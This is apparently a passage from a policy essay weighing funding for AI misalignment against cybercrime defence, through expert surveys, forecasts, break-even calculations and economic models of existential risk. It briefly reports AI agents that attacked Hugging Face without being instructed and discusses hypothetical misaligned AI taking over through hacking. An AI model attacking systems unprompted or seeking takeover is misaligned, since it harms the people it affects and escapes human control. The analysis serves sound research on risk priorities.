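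The audience had chosen to attend a talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which explains much of the difference. Responses to another question, worded identically for both groups, show how strong this kind of selection can be. Before the talk, 93 percent of the 89 agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Wording probably contributed to the first difference too. Kestin and Soares told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which rules out some ways people might avoid disaster. The 2023 survey did not include that assumption.

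Well-known people also give their own probabilities of existential catastrophe, often called "P(doom)". *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts two computer scientists, Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance at 99 percent, and Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. Such numbers are useful for learning what someone believes, but they aren't measurements, because they aren't based on a count of past cases. Two people who both say 20 percent may also disagree, if one means during this century whatever anyone does and the other means within the next decade without new regulation. Fame doesn't make an estimate more accurate, and a famous person's revised estimate is evidence about AI only if they had good reasons for changing it.

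### Tools or agents

Field wanted to know why experts differ so much. He emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a large machine learning conference. The 111 who answered rated their agreement with nine statements about AI risk.

Opinion fell into two clusters. People who expected future AI systems to be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that warnings of catastrophe are overstated and that people can always switch off a system that misbehaves. People in the other cluster saw advanced AI as an agent, expected it to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Safety researchers and academics differed sharply on whether people can always turn AI off, averaging 1.29 and 2.93 respectively on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement).

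This may be the root of the dispute over priorities, although Field didn't ask about hacking. If AI remains a tool, the main danger is the person using it, so misuse naturally comes first. But keeping AI away from criminals leaves the larger problem unsolved if it becomes an agent. The agents that attacked Hugging Face are evidence against the simplest version of the tool view, since nobody told them to do it. They are weaker evidence on whether AI can be switched off, because the off switch still worked once OpenAI knew about them.

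The clusters are tendencies, and they overlap. In Field's sample, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The two views are consistent, because someone can think a 2 percent chance of disaster deserves serious work and still think an estimate of 50 percent is absurd.

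Field also found that the least concerned experts knew least about AI safety. Some 63 percent of all respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea behind much of the case for catastrophe. He concludes that safety researchers should explain their concepts better. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers, so their worry may have come first. The sample also included only about ten safety researchers, most of whom had taken part in a Cambridge fellowship on AI safety.

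In the Harvard results, greater knowledge did not consistently go with greater concern. Attendees' familiarity with the subject did not correlate significantly with their estimates before the talk. Sixty percent of those who knew a little about it raised their estimates afterwards, and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Ten people are too few to support a firm conclusion, but Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to weigh the counterarguments in the discussion.

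### How soon the long run might arrive

Timing is another source of disagreement. In Field's survey, 42 percent agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is too far away to be worth worrying about. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives some support to the idea that AGI is decades away. In April and May 2026, the institute asked when most of its panel would agree that AGI exists. Under its standard, which differs from Field's, the system must be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and outperform nine out of ten professionals at almost all the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if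 it did, a median date of 2050. That makes the chance about 20 percent by 2039 and about 40 percent by 2050. Superforecasters' median date was 2047.

The AI Futures Project, a small group of forecasters, described a much faster timeline in its scenario *AI 2027* (2025). In it, AI systems take over most AI research during 2027, each generation speeds up the development of the next, and superintelligence arrives around the end of that year.

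The scenario and the panel's forecast are not strictly comparable. A system could transform research inside a laboratory well before it is sold at a reasonable price and a panel of experts agrees on what it is. The panel also gave probabilities, whereas a scenario describes one possible course of events with no probability attached.

The larger panel has more varied members, and its forecasts don't depend on a few people who have written at length about rapid progress. But it has recently underestimated how fast AI is advancing. The same survey asked how long a software task, by METR's measure, AI would be able to complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 when the survey opened. Eighteen days after it opened, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview, only slightly less than the median forecast for the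 end of the year.

If events follow the scenario even roughly, a long-run danger may be no more than a year or two away. Misalignment in systems far more capable than today's would then fall within the Delphi study's five-year window, and funders could no longer postpone the problem on the grounds that it is distant. They would also have more reason to fund measures that can be put in place quickly, such as monitoring and isolating agents.

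Short timelines also bring better hacking tools sooner, so they make both risks more urgent, though apparently not equally. In the panel's forecasts, cybercrime losses in 2031 are about 50% higher under rapid progress than under slow progress, while an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 is five times as likely. Anyone who comes to expect faster progress should therefore shift some weight towards the extreme outcomes, although we can't tell from these forecasts how much of that weight belongs to misalignment.

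### Forecasting what has never happened

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were resolved within months or a few years, and no one has a comparable record on catastrophes. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 and another gives 5 percent. A catastrophe might leave no one to compare their forecasts. If none happens by 2050, the first forecaster will have given that outcome a 99 percent chance and the second 95 percent, so after more than twenty years the evidence will favour the first by a ratio of only 1.04 to 1.

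Experience with other subjects suggests lowering the experts' figures, though how far to lower them is a guess. Saeri and colleagues cite research finding that specialists often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do, and they warn that the people who answer surveys about AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Of the 826 experts whose invitations they could track, 20 percent completed the survey. Field's response rate was 10 percent. On the other hand, specialists may know about dangers that generalists overlook, and the panel's superforecasters were more worried than its experts about an event with 50 deaths.

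Even when a question has a clear answer, a forecaster can predict an event almost perfectly and still get the question wrong because of a small detail in its wording. The panel's median expert gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

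The cybercrime forecasts can soon be checked against the losses the FBI reports every year, so forecasters who were too low for 2026 can correct their figure for 2028. Forecasters who estimate the probability of extinction will get no such feedback, even if their estimate is ten times too high or too low.

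## Economic and decision models for comparing the two

A measure that lowers the probability of a catastrophe is worth Δp × L, where Δp is the fall in probability and L is the loss if the catastrophe happens. A measure against a harm that recurs every year is worth f × D, where D is the yearly damage and f is the share the measure prevents. If both cost the same, the catastrophe measure is the better choice when Δp is larger than f × D ÷ L. This break-even value makes the dispute easier to work through, because people can ask what a particular measure achieves without first agreeing on which danger is bigger.

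A government prevents more harm by putting each extra million wherever it prevents the most than by dividing its money in proportion to each risk's total expected loss. A proportional split would keep funding the larger risk long after the good projects there had run out. The best projects usually get money first, so the return falls as spending grows. Once the last million spent on each risk prevents the same amount of harm, moving money between them can't improve the budget. Reaching that point usually means spending something on each.

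### A worked example

Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expect reported cybercrime losses of $70 billion in 2031 if AI progresses rapidly. A programme that prevented a tenth of those losses would save $7 billion a year. In the same survey, the deaths of a tenth of humanity, about 820 million people, count as a catastrophe. At $10 million a life, the loss would be $8.2 quadrillion, roughly seventy times the world's annual output.

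Dividing $7 billion by $8.2 quadrillion gives a break-even fall in probability of about one in 1.2 million. The experts' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030, again with rapid progress, was 1 percent, so a measure would only have to remove one part in 12,000 of that risk to match the cyber programme. With slow progress, the median was 0.08 percent, and the measure would have to remove about one part in 940. On these numbers, work on misalignment seems easily the better choice.

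Every input is open to question, though. The table changes one at a time and keeps the others as they were.

| Change to the example | Break-even fall in probability |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1.2 million |
| Only a tenth of the $70 billion comes from software flaws | 1 in 12 million |
| Yearly cyber losses are $500 billion | 1 in 160,000 |
| The cyber programme works for ten years | 1 in 120,000 |
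| A life is worth $1.7 million, in line with average world income | 1 in 200,000 |
| Only American lives count (34 million deaths) | 1 in 49,000 |
| The catastrophe kills everyone | 1 in 12 million |

The $70 billion includes many scams and leaves out losses that victims don't report to the FBI. Worldwide losses are larger, but nobody knows by how much. *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, surveys 27 estimates and leaves out harms that are hard to measure, such as stolen intellectual property. The $500 billion in the table is an illustrative figure from *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), with components chosen to add up to it.

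A forecast for a typical year also leaves out rare, extreme attacks. According to GovAI's *Threat Modeling*, to be catastrophic, an attack on the US power grid would have to black out around 100 million people for about a week. That is roughly 10,000 times more disruption than any cyberattack on a grid has caused. If such an attack cost $1 trillion and had a 1 percent chance of happening each year, it would add $10 billion to the expected yearly loss, and preventing a tenth of that loss would be worth another $1 billion a year.

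The $10 million is the value of a statistical life in the United States, which is based on what people pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their own risk of dying by one in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists estimate these amounts largely from the extra wages people earn in dangerous jobs. The method works for road safety, but it is harder to justify for the lives of a tenth of humanity, because people could never pay the total.

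People with lower incomes pay less for safety because they have less to spend. The average income worldwide is about a sixth of the American one, so a value per life scaled to income would be about $1.7 million. Many people find it offensive to value a poor person's life at less. But valuing every life at the American rate while counting money lost to hackers in plain dollars is also inconsistent, because losing $1,000 hurts a poor family far more than a rich one. Comparing American deaths with American cyber losses avoids the problem and raises the break-even fall to one in 49,000.

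The changes matter more in combination. With worldwide cyber losses of $500 billion, a programme that works for ten years and a life valued at $1.7 million, the break-even fall in risk is about one in 2,800. If the risk is 1 percent, the programme would have to remove nearly 4 percent of it, which is a large reduction for one programme.

### Can anyone know so small a change?

No experiment could detect a fall in the probability of catastrophe from 1 percent to 0.9999 percent, so a funder has to estimate it by reasoning. Suppose a research project has a 10 percent chance of producing a useful method, AI companies have a 10 percent chance of adopting it, and the method would then remove 1 percent of a 1 percent risk. The expected reduction in risk is one in a million, slightly better than the original break-even value. If the chance of adoption is 5 percent, the project falls well below break-even,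 and few people could say with any confidence whether 5 or 10 percent is right.

Even the direction of the change may be uncertain. Safety research can make AI more capable as well as safer, and Gan (2026) includes this problem in some of the cases he models in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. Suppose a project will either lower or raise the probability of catastrophe by one in 100,000. It beats the cyber programme if the funder is 55 percent sure that it lowers the probability, but loses at 54 percent.

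A cyber programme is much easier to test. A government could pay half of its hospitals to install patches faster, then compare the number of break-ins in the two groups. Nobody can run a test like this for misalignment. The most important number in the comparison is how much safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe, and it has the least evidence. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, notes that nobody has measured it.

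### How much is worth spending

The economist Charles Jones compares the risk from AI to the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality risk of around 0.3 percent. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as high. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head.

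Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, turns this into a model. People divide their income between consumption and safety for a period of ten years, and at the end of it they face a single risk of extinction. If they spend x on safety, the risk is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−kx)

where δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of it that money can remove, and k sets how quickly money removes it. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1 percent and φ is one half. Spending an entire year's GDP removes half of the removable risk, and spending another year's GDP removes half of what is left. People should keep spending until another dollar of safety is worth no more to them than another dollar of consumption.

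In the baseline, the best amount to spend on reducing the risk is 15.8 percent of GDP every year. Jones also ran the model ten million times with inputs drawn at random, including values of δ₀ between 0 and 2 percent. The best amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent, typically because the risk was small or money did little to reduce it. Jones places no value on future generations in any of these calculations.

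The baseline, however, is hard to reconcile with Jones's value of life. By his figures, removing all the removable risk is worth 60 percent of one year's GDP. But spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years costs about one and a half years' GDP and removes only two thirds of that risk. The model appears to measure the value of life in years of income and the cost of safety in ten-year periods, which makes safety look ten times as valuable as it should.

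In the formula for the best amount to spend, the risk and the value of life appear only as a product. With consistent units, each baseline result therefore applies to a risk ten times as high as the one stated. The 8.3 percent of GDP that Jones gives for a risk of 0.5 percent is then the best amount for a risk of 5 percent, which was the median estimate in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. At a risk of 1 percent, even the first dollar would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount would be zero. The finding that spending at least 1 percent of GDP is usually worthwhile probably no longer holds for risks of up to 2 percent, but the case for large spending is still good for anyone who accepts the researchers' median.

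Other economists have questioned the inputs. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Lashkari points out that it is much less clear what spending on AI safety would achieve than what lockdowns achieved. Many safety proposals would also slow AI down, and the delay to its benefits has to be counted against them. Lashkari also quotes critics who think the surveys behind the risk estimates exaggerate the danger.

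In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) looks at what governments have paid to prevent extinction. The United States has spent perhaps $3 billion on defence against asteroids, and Chevalier guesses that this halved a very small risk. The spending makes sense if an American life is worth about $750,000, a tenth of the discounted value Jones uses. If every life were valued at that amount, the break-even fall in risk in the worked example would be about one in 88,000. Spending may be low because people value preventing extinction less than the sum of the lives it would save, because voters find tiny risks hard to judge, or because each country hopes another will pay.

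The existential risk in Jones's model includes both people using AI to design a deadly virus and a superintelligence turning on humanity. The model could therefore justify a large budget for reducing existential risk from AI, but it couldn't determine how much of the money should go to misalignment.

### How much risk is worth taking

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, deal with misalignment more directly. They imagine a planner who wants the best for humanity and can choose whether to build AI that takes over running the economy. Consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year without the AI and by 30 percent a year with an aligned one. If the AI is misaligned, everyone dies immediately. The planner should build it only if the probability of misalignment is below 1 − W₀/W₁, where W₀ is total welfare without the AI and W₁ is total welfare with an aligned one.

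In Growiec and Prettner's preferred case, the limit is 0.28 percent. It depends heavily on θ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. If θ is above 1, there is a ceiling on a person's well-being, however rich that person becomes. They use 1.5, which is in line with many estimates of how people treat ordinary risks.

| θ | Highest acceptable probability of extinction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
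| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | about 1 in 87,000 |

The acceptable risk of 0.28 percent also depends on an assumption about how little people could consume before life was no better than death. The results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. With θ at 1.5, this puts their well-being at 99.5 percent of its ceiling. Even endless growth could add only half a percent, so the planner won't accept even a half-percent chance of losing everything. If people consume only 100 times the minimum, they are at 90 percent of the ceiling, and the same formula gives an acceptable risk of about 6 percent, more than twenty times as high.

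Growiec and Prettner also calculate that, with θ at 1, the planner would give up as much as 87.5 percent of all consumption, every year, forever, to avoid a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. But the 87.5 percent figure is for removing the risk entirely, and they don't estimate how much a given amount of spending would reduce it. The figure therefore doesn't show whether a particular safety project is worth funding.

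Immediate extinction is also a strong assumption. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) observes that economic work on AI catastrophe assumes a misaligned superintelligence will harm humans. If such a superintelligence might leave people alive and fairly well off, the planner could accept a higher probability of misalignment.

### A case that needs no future generations

Much of the philosophical writing on existential risk relies on the enormous number of people who might live in the future. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments don't need this argument and shouldn't use it. Many voters don't accept that it would be a terrible loss if future people never existed. Taken seriously, the argument would also justify cutting pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in risk, and no democracy would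 keep such a policy for long.

Their alternative is the cost-benefit analysis that the US government already uses for roads and pollution. They consider a ten-year package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, and define a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. The calculation goes as follows:

1. The package costs less than $400 billion and lowers the probability of a catastrophe during the decade by 0.1 percentage points.
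2. A catastrophe would kill at least five ninths of the world's population, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points.
3. Among 330 million Americans, this prevents 181,500 expected deaths.
4. At $7 million a life, a low figure by US standards, this is worth $1.27 trillion.
5. If the benefit comes only after ten years, and each year's delay lowers its value by 7 percent, it is worth $646 billion today.

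The package is therefore worth its cost. About 80 percent of the years of life it saves belong to Americans who are already alive, so it would be worth the cost even if only they counted.

The weak step is the assumed 0.1-point reduction in risk, which Shulman and Thornley defend as a low bar without deriving it from evidence. Most of the money would go to preventing pandemics, and they estimate that at most $10 billion of the total would go to AI safety and governance. At the same prices, that part would pay for itself if it lowered the probability of catastrophe by about one in 65,000. This is plausible but depends on the same kind of judgement as the worked example.

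Shulman and Thornley point out that pandemic measures would be worth their cost even if they only prevented pandemics about as bad as Covid-19, which happen often enough for people to estimate a base rate. Software security has the same advantage, since it prevents ordinary losses whether or not a catastrophe ever threatens.

### Tiny probabilities and enormous losses

Such calculations can lead to conclusions that almost nobody accepts. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) cites one by Bostrom, who supposes a 1 percent chance that the future could hold 10⁵² happy lives. Lowering existential risk by a billionth of a percentage point would then do far more good than saving a billion people. By the same reasoning, a government should let hackers shut down every hospital if this made extinction very slightly less likely.

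*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) describes fanaticism as paying too much attention to the size of the stakes and too little to how credible they are. The paper compares rules for people who are unsure which moral theory is correct, and finds that choosing the option with the highest median value avoids fanaticism completely. But the median ignores unlikely outcomes, even when they matter. For example, someone who used this rule for everyday decisions would never insure their house, because it probably won't burn down.

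Another solution is to limit how good or bad an outcome can be. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) explains that many decision theorists have taken this view, but that it requires them to give up the idea that adding one more happy life is equally good no matter how many others there are.

The worked example is much less exposed to fanaticism than Bostrom's calculation because it counts only people alive today. Its loss can't exceed $82 quadrillion even if everyone dies. The one in 1.2 million is the effect of a single measure, not the probability of the danger. If 10,000 projects would together remove a 1 percent risk, each lowers it by only one in a million. A funder who rejected every project for having too small an effect would leave the whole risk in place.

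This reply is convincing only if the 1 percent has some basis. Anyone can make up a story that gives a project a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the end of the world. Funders therefore need a reason to believe each step by which the project would prevent the catastrophe, and they should be suspicious when the case for funding it rests entirely on the size of the loss.

### Unknown probabilities

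All of these calculations use a single best guess for each probability. Lashkari asks whether people should be more cautious when they don't know the probabilities, and suggests the max-min rule, which is to choose the option whose worst plausible result is best.

Max-min gives different answers depending on what is uncertain. Suppose a misalignment project lowers the probability of catastrophe by between zero and one in 10,000, making it worth between nothing and $820 billion. Max-min favours a cyber programme worth $7 billion, because the misalignment project might do nothing. But if the project removes a known, fixed share of the risk and only the size of the risk is uncertain, the worst case is a very high risk. The project then prevents a great deal of harm, so max-min may favour it.

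Another rule, minimax regret, is to avoid the choice you might later regret most. Choosing the cyber programme could mean missing out on $813 billion, while choosing the misalignment project could waste at most $7 billion, so this rule favours the project. Both rules are reasonable but favour different choices, so caution alone can't settle which to prioritise.

Gan's *Risk Ceilings* offers a more practical way to handle the uncertainty. A regulator promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and to delay AI by no more than a year. In Gan's scenario, the most advanced model would pose a risk 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve the risk nearly six times. Each halving takes about three months if an AI company devotes all its computing power to safety research. The regulator can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57 percent as productive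 as the scenario assumes. Gan takes the starting numbers from the AI Futures Project's judgements, so the 57 percent is only an illustration, but a regulator could use the method to work out what it needs to know before promising anything.

People who disagree about how large the risk is can still agree on some decisions, such as where a company should get extra computing power for safety. In his other paper, Gan asks whether it should come from what the company uses to serve customers or from what it uses to make its models more capable. The answer depends mainly on how much of the computing power customers could use once development ends, and it is the same whether the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent or 25 percent.

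### Later harms and present victims

Governments usually give less weight to costs and benefits that come later. US agencies use discount rates of 2 to 7 percent a year, partly because money spent now could earn a return elsewhere. If the catastrophe in the worked example is 50 years away, a rate of 7 percent raises the break-even fall from one in 1.2 million to one in 40,000, while a rate of 2 percent raises it only to about one in 430,000.

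High discount rates have strange consequences over long periods. At 3 percent, Growiec and Prettner's planner would build an AI that was certain to kill everyone, as long as it did so at least 196 years after taking over. At 1 percent, the minimum would be 613 years. Many philosophers think a death matters just as much whenever it happens, and on that view the only good reason to discount is the return on other investments. The dispute matters less if dangerous AI is close, because even a 7 percent rate reduces the weight of a loss three years away by less than a fifth.

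Another objection is that these calculations are unfair to people already being harmed. On this view, a patient whose operation is cancelled because of a ransomware attack has a stronger claim to help than people who might die in a disaster that may never happen. The dollar figures also understate what victims suffer, since a $50,000 loss that a bank would hardly notice may be everything a pensioner has.

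A funder can include this concern by giving present victims extra weight. Counting their losses five times raises the break-even fall to about one in 230,000, a smaller change than some in the table. Shulman and Thornley's calculation also weakens the contrast, because most of the people a catastrophe would kill in the next decade are alive now. The concern is stronger against spending justified by distant generations. It is also a good reason to keep paying for basic protection, such as security for hospitals, even if a calculation puts something else slightly ahead.

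### When one measure reduces both risks

The worked example treats the two measures as if each affected only one risk. But better software security could also make an AI takeover harder, and alignment work also prevents ordinary damage, such as break-ins by AI agents. A fairer formula gives every measure both kinds of benefit:

value = bounded damage prevented + Δp × L

Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI, half of the ways it could happen depend on hacking, and the cyber programme would block one in a thousand of those. The programme would lower the probability of catastrophe by 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.001, or one in 200,000. If a catastrophe is valued at a loss of $8.2 quadrillion, that reduction is worth $41 billion, nearly six times the $7 billion in ordinary losses that the programme prevents. The programme's total value rises to $48 billion, and a misalignment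 project would have to lower the probability of catastrophe by about one in 170,000 to match it.

These inputs are invented. If the programme instead blocked one route in a million, which is credible for a system that finds flaws faster than people can patch them, the extra benefit would be only $41 million. This benefit is as hard to measure as that of alignment research, so people who prefer cyber programmes for their measurable benefits should be careful about using this argument.

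The effect can also be negative. Companies that train AI to find software flaws give it a skill that a misaligned system could use. If this raised the probability of catastrophe by more than one in 1.2 million, the harm would outweigh the $7 billion. Installing patches, keeping backups and separating important networks don't carry this danger, so the extra benefit is more likely to apply to them than to more powerful tools for finding flaws.

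The benefits of alignment work and security work also don't simply add up. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a powerful system is misaligned and a 10 percent chance that such a system could take over, for a total risk of 1 percent. Halving either probability removes half a percentage point. Halving both removes three quarters of a point, because some of the systems that better security would have stopped are no longer misaligned. A government that already has good security should therefore expect somewhat less protection against takeover from its next alignment project, and one that has made progress on alignment should expect less from its next security project. Security would still prevent the same ordinary losses.

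## Does attention to one risk come at the other's expense?

Many critics of the debate about human extinction argue that it draws public concern, money or regulation away from the damage AI already does. This claim is about the debate's effects, so someone can accept it and still think misalignment is dangerous. The effects on concern, money and regulation need separate tests, because a voter can worry about two dangers at once more easily than a committee can draft two laws at once.

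### The claim and its mirror image

A 2023 *Nature* editorial, whose title told people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday, argued that such talk makes AI look all-powerful, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating today's products. It also argued that the talk lets a small group of executives dominate the discussion. In a 2024 blog post that Swoboda and colleagues summarize, Thorstad adds that companies can look responsible by warning about the future while they escape pressure over the present. Richards and colleagues suggest that attention collects on one subject because institutions have a finite amount of it and people take cues from one another about where to direct it.

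Together these points make a stronger argument than the slogan about distraction, because the argument holds even if people care about privacy as much as before. A privacy rule still goes unwritten if the official who would have drafted it spends the year preparing a summit on extinction.

The critics rarely mention hacking, and their argument applies less well to it because a large industry has a commercial interest in keeping people's attention on it.

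People who worry about misalignment sometimes make the opposite complaint, that emergencies crowd out preparation. A security team has to install an urgent patch this week, but research on hidden goals has no such deadline. *Why They Disagree* (2025) maps arguments about AI risk. It attributes to six speakers the view that complacency and denial delay safety work, partly because humanity responds only to immediate crises. Only one speaker argues that speculation obscures present harms. These counts depend on whose arguments the study included, so they don't show which view is more common or correct.

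### What headlines do to people's worries

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides the best test of the claim about public concern. Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines about existential threats, each with a few opening lines. A second group read about immediate dangers, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that what the groups read would differ in content but not style.

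Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome is within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table shows how the existential headlines changed the average rating. An asterisk marks a change that was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

| Rating | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
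|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42* | +0.11* |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 predictions in advance. If none of the effects existed, the usual 5 percent standard would produce three or four false alarms.

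The fall of 0.42 points is the only sign of distraction in the table. It was clearly significant before the correction and narrowly missed the cutoff after it, so it deserves some weight. But the third experiment was larger, and its participants rated every statement rather than one random statement per category. Its figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a fall of 0.42. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that they "do not find consistent evidence" of distraction, a more cautious claim than the one in their title.

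In all groups, participants thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

The experiments can't show that the distraction claim is simply untrue, although *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a blog post, concludes that they do. Participants read a few headlines once and answered straight away, unlike people exposed to years of news coverage. They also rated each risk separately, so they could rate one highly without lowering their rating of the other. A senator may be as worried about deepfakes as ever and still use the only available hearing slot for extinction risk. None of the experiments was designed to study legislators or funders, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, accordingly treats the effect on institutions, funding and regulation as an open question.

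Campaigners may have less reason to compete than either complaint suggests. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI and found that those about jobs, relationships or mental health raised public concern. They argue that warnings of extinction have not mobilized people for long. If they are right, people who want action on misalignment may do better if they also talk about nearer harms.

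### What happened to laws and grants

Existential risk from AI became front-page news in the spring of 2023, when hundreds of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement comparing it to pandemics and nuclear war. Work on present harms mostly didn't shrink afterwards, which is evidence against the simple form of the claim that existential risk distracts from them. Google searches for AI ethics rose. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, up from $570,000 in 2021. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs.

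The British government's AI Safety Summit a month later fits the claim better, because three of its four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk. The organizers said that existing national and international processes were better suited to the other harms.

This evidence is old, and it doesn't show how much would have been spent on present harms without the distraction of long-run risks. ChatGPT increased interest in everything to do with AI, so spending on present harms could have grown by less than it otherwise would have. If a field's budget rises from 10 to 15 million dollars but would otherwise have reached 20 million, the distraction cost it 5 million, even though its budget was never cut. Foundations also take months to decide on grants, so the awards of August 2023 may reflect priorities from before the headlines. An executive order is useful only if it is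 enforced, and President Trump revoked Biden's in January 2025.

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. In their version, such talk increases hype and investment, leads executives to dominate policy debates while asking to regulate themselves, leads companies to steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. These effects then distract from present harms. For each effect, they ask whether it happens, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

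The causal claim fails for most of the effects. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to 2023, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Executives already had power and money, and those in other industries, such as tobacco, have usually played down the dangers of their products. As for politicians, California's governor signed bills against deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk. That example is weaker now because he signed a different law on catastrophic risk the following year, though this doesn't show that laws against deepfakes lost out.

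Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing biased or abusive text from training data may be a priority for one camp and useless to the other. They conclude that the distraction claim is largely unsupported, which seems right, though the claim could still be true. One of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about existential risk.

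### Price's case for handling both

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) starts from a rule of ordinary risk management: the worse a possible failure, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals in its booster rockets fail. Managers overruled them, and the shuttle exploded, killing seven people. Price thinks the *Nature* editorial made a similar mistake by dismissing a warning from leading scientists without the expertise to show that they were wrong.

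The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to set a catastrophic risk aside. Price suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights, as a crude upper bound on the acceptable risk to the species. The median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 5 percent, is half a million times higher. The two figures are hardly comparable, since one is per flight and the other covers the whole future of a technology, but the gap is so wide that this makes little difference to his point.

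Price responds to the worry about invented catastrophes by arguing that people have to rely on experts to filter them out, and that the probabilities experts give for an AI catastrophe are far from tiny.

He also gives practical reasons for one community to handle short-term and long-term risks together. Regulators have to deal with both, decisions made now limit later choices, and separate groups of specialists may waste effort. For example, a rule that companies keep full records of what their agents do would help police trace a criminal and help researchers find sabotage.

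His argument works against people who dismiss misalignment, but much less well against someone who takes it seriously and would still rather pay hospitals to install software patches. We can use a low bar to choose which risks to consider, but how much money each should get still depends on the marginal value of spending on it. An attack on several countries' power grids would also clear that bar, though it has never happened either.

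### Where the money goes

The funding platform Manifund lists the main philanthropic funders of AI safety in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November. The entries add up to about $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. More than half of the 2026 money comes from one foundation, Coefficient Giving. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), its commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building were $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and are on track to pass $1 billion in 2026.

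The market research company Gartner (2026) forecasts worldwide spending of $51.3 billion on "AI cybersecurity" in 2026. In *Forecast*, its analysts Upadhyay, Canales and colleagues (2025) expected total spending on information security to reach $244 billion. The larger figure includes the smaller one, as Software Strategies Blog explains, so adding them would count the same spending twice.

| Spending | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | Main problem with the figure |
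|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety philanthropy | $0.57 billion | $1.85 billion | Includes policy, training and some cyber defence, and counts some grants twice |
| AI cybersecurity | $25.9 billion | $51.3 billion | Probably covers any security product that uses AI, whoever the attacker is |

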